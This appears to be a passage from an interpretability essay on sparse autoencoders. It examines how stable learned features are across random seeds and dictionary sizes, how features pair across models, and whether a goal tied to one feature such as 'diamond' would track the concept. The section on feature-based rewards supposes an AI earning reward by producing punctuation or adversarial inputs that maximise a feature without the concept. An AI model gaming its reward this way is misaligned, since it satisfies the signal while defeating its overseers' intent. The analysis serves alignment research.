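The function σ removes negative numbers and, in some versions, small ones. Each entry of f is the activation of one *feature*, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The features together make up a *dictionary*. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise the average over many tokens of

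‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty, often the sum of the activations, that encourages the autoencoder to describe each token with few features. A common alternative, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

The penalty can affect which concepts get a feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the vector for a blue square is their sum. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, rebuilds that vector with two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, rebuilds it with a single "blue square" feature. That feature's direction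 also has length 1, so its activation is √2 and the penalty is only 1.41λ.

Training therefore favours the nine combinations once the dictionary has room for them, although the network still represents colour and shape separately. Both dictionaries rebuild the vectors perfectly, but the first has a feature for blue, while the second has one for blue squares instead. Similarly, a dictionary trained on a network that represents clarity and hardness might contain a diamond feature or just features for the two properties.

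### The same model with a different random start

Training starts from random numbers, and different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several dictionaries on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

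Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries had 131,072 features, the figure was 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

These figures are low for such an easy comparison. Both dictionaries describe the same vectors, so we can compare their directions coordinate by coordinate, which we can't do between a person and a machine. The pairing algorithm finds the best pairing exactly, so poor search doesn't explain the misses.

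Some of the unshared features also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the algorithm could only pair it with a feature for characters inside longer words. If diamond were a feature like this, we might find it in one dictionary but not in another.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller model, with a looser test. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and checked whether each feature had a close match anywhere in the others, comparing only the decoder's directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing these unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, and the unstable features' descriptions often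 referred to spelling or punctuation.

That is encouraging for diamond, which isn't a spelling pattern. But the unstable features were rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and diamond comes up far less often than that in most text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise reports that rare features vary most between seeds. It adds that fewer than half of all features often recur, though broader clusters of related features may be more consistent.

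In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of activations, had almost no unstable features but rebuilt the vectors less accurately. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that two dictionaries can work equally well without having the same features.

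Reports of high stability also need checking. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), one method appeared stable partly because every run began with the same dictionary. A readable description also doesn't prove that a feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing, few features recurred, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

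### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the error in rebuilding the model's vectors. A feature that lowered the error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it probably duplicated something already there.

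They found both kinds. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the smallest dictionary, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Others were narrower versions of features in the smallest dictionary, and some resembled several of its features at once, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues also cite a quite fine split, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text.

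They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, to see whether its features had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the directions, so the original features may contain something this breakdown misses.

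The size of the dictionary determines which features have rows in the AI's table of distances. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces the single diamond feature with three, for diamonds in rings, in drill bits and on playing cards. None of the three then has the same relations to its neighbours as our concept of diamond has to its own, but a one-to-one match would have to choose one of them.

### The case for fixed units

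Dictionaries might vary even if the model has a fixed set of features, because each dictionary may recover only some of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop this idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assuming that every vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M. They prove that, under certain conditions, any other dictionary that reconstructs the vectors exactly must use at least K features for some inputs. If it has fewer than M features in total, it must use at least 2K for some inputs.

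The theorem requires features to occur in every combination and to vary independently in strength. The coloured shapes can be described by nine combinations, with one feature per input instead of two, but they don't contradict the theorem because they break both conditions. Nothing is both red and blue, and blue always has the same strength. If some blue squares were paler than others, a single "blue square" direction couldn't rebuild them all. Real concepts often break the conditions too. For example, anything about jazz is also about music. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for such hierarchies, under which we can recover when each feature is active but not its exact direction.

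The theory was tested on two models that turn text into embeddings. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of size 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, which is expected if features split, but it recovered in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, so some splitting may come from too strict a limit on how many features can be used at once.

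This is good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only break features into ever smaller pieces. It is weaker evidence about a particular concept such as diamond, because the theory guarantees recovery only for common features. For a dictionary of size m, the guarantee covers a feature only if it is more frequent, by some constant factor, than all the features ranked below m combined. If frequency falls with the square of rank, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many features. Simulations recovered many more features than the theory guarantees. But we cannot check whether features that first appear in the largest dictionary would persist in a larger one.

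The network's own neurons might be better units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He reports that in an image network with improved architecture, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are also "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

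If they are right, each network has a set of units that doesn't depend on an autoencoder's random start. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Even a well-understood neuron may represent more than one concept: Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

A third approach uses no list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. This could be more useful than a list for finding diamond, but the copies can already use English, so the method relies on what the model has learned about human words as well as on relations among its vectors. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly require the descriptions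 to be faithful.

### Pairing features between models

Dictionaries from different language models are harder to compare, because their directions lie in different spaces. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most closely with its own, token by token. The two models had to divide text into tokens in the same way so that their activations would line up.

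The shared text is a strong anchor because each of its 10,000 to 30,000 tokens provides a known correspondence between the models. Lan and colleagues compared the relations among features only after pairing them. They also discarded pairs whose features responded mainly to punctuation, had no top word in common, or shared a partner with another feature. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

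One of the two similarity measures allows linear maps of both spaces, and the other correlates the two tables of distances. For middle layers of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the first gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The second gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero.

The second figure matters more for matching by relations, because that method uses only the distances. Colour judgements from people with typical and colour-blind vision correlated at 0.66, and matching them still failed. Lan and colleagues didn't try to recover the pairs from distances alone, but their results suggest that it would be difficult.

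Two groups of features can also match as a whole even if individual features are paired wrongly. In two Pythia models, 24 paired features for emotions scored 0.83 on the first measure, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. This is strong evidence that the groups are arranged similarly, but not that each feature for anger or grief has the right partner. Paired features can also have correlated activations without their directions being arranged similarly. In one set of pairs, the average activation correlation was about 0.6, but the two sets of directions scored about 0.03. Lan and colleagues claim only that the spaces are similar, and say that different models may well learn different features.

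To use this method with a person, we would need the person's "activations" on the same text. In practice, someone would have to mark which passages are about diamond, and we would look for the feature that best fits the marks.

### What a goal attached to one feature would pursue

Developers may want to attach goals to features. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using a model's internal features as rewards in training. It criticises the usual alternative, training a separate model to predict human judgements, because many such models can fit the same limited data. A feature chosen by its fit to labelled examples can have a similar problem.

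*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined a feature that seemed to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. Given one text of each kind, the feature's activation would rank them correctly 82% of the time. However, the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and it separated the texts because more of the AI texts in the collection ended with a full stop. A system rewarded for activating this feature could therefore earn its reward by producing punctuation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) also finds that a feature's description does not reliably predict how the feature behaves.

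Maximising a feature can go wrong even if it is the right feature and responds to every real diamond we show it. Suppose the network represents clarity and hardness as two numbers, and the diamond feature is their sum divided by √2. An ordinary diamond, with clarity 1 and hardness 1, scores 1.41. A completely opaque material, with clarity 0 and hardness 3, scores 2.12, so a maximiser would prefer it to diamond.

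*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that replaced words in text. They aimed to activate 205 features in Gemma and Llama models as strongly as possible while keeping the text fluent. For about 95% of the features, the edited text produced a stronger response than the best example from a large collection of ordinary text. A program that did not try to preserve fluency mostly produced text outside the range the team counted as fluent.

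The edited text sometimes showed more clearly what a feature represented. One feature seemed to be about recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another had a misleading description and mostly responded to the number "1". The ordinary examples that activate a feature most strongly, which researchers often use to name it, can therefore be a poor guide to what would maximise it.

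*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. For one image, the predicted response in the brain's face area was about four times as strong as for a portrait photograph. The colour version looks somewhat like a face, but the paper cautions that the model isn't treating the image as a face "in any everyday sense". A system rewarded for this response would get more reward by displaying that image than by showing a person.

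Limiting the score doesn't solve the problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divided the score by the length of the network's vector, so that only its direction mattered. That would rule out the very hard, opaque material, because the highest score requires clarity and hardness in equal amounts. But maximising this score still often produced fine-grained patterns that didn't look like the concept, probably because very different images can produce similar vectors in the network.

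The researchers produced recognisable cats, cars and pool tables when they randomly transformed the image after each step, which favours more natural images. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) creates an image whose internal vector matches that of a word such as "Jupiter", then tests whether a second model recognises Jupiter in it. An image that exploits a quirk of the first model is less likely to pass. But both methods add information from outside the feature, and an AI maximising the feature alone would have no reason to use either.

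### A region instead of a single feature

If single features are unreliable, a goal could refer to a subspace that several of them share. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features seldom reappear individually but together span much the same subspace in every run. They reproduced this in an artificial example with 100 features. Almost every run recovered the 80 that pointed in unrelated directions. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the features found there reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

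The runs still largely agreed on the plane. Different sets of directions can describe the same plane, much as different rotations fit the colour ring, and the random start influences which set a dictionary learns. The team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

A goal that refers to the whole plane would be more stable, but it couldn't distinguish between the things in that plane. Suppose diamond, moissanite and ruby all lie in one plane, and we give each two scores, one for how much of its vector lies along the diamond direction and one for how much lies within the plane.

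| Item | Angle from diamond | Score on diamond direction | Score on plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0° | 1.00 | 1 |
| Moissanite | 20° | 0.94 | 1 |
| Ruby | 60° | 0.50 | 1 |

A maximiser using the plane would make whichever stone was easiest to make. Real regions can also have far more than two dimensions. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, so a goal defined by that subspace would exclude very little.

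We could avoid some of this vagueness by keeping only features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the model's vectors almost as well as an ordinary one. This would help if diamond were among the recurring features, but a rare concept may not recur.

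Labels could also narrow down a region. If relations reduce 65,536 features to a group of 64, six yes-or-no labels could be enough to pick one out, instead of the sixteen needed for the full set. But the group may contain features for clear stones and for engagement rings and none for diamond itself.

Someone could then use labelled examples to fit a new direction within the region. *Navigating Neural Space* shows that the direction that best separates examples with a concept from those without it can differ from the concept's own direction, because unrelated signals affect the fit. For example, if most of the labelled diamonds were in rings, a ring with a glass stone might score higher on the new direction than a loose diamond.
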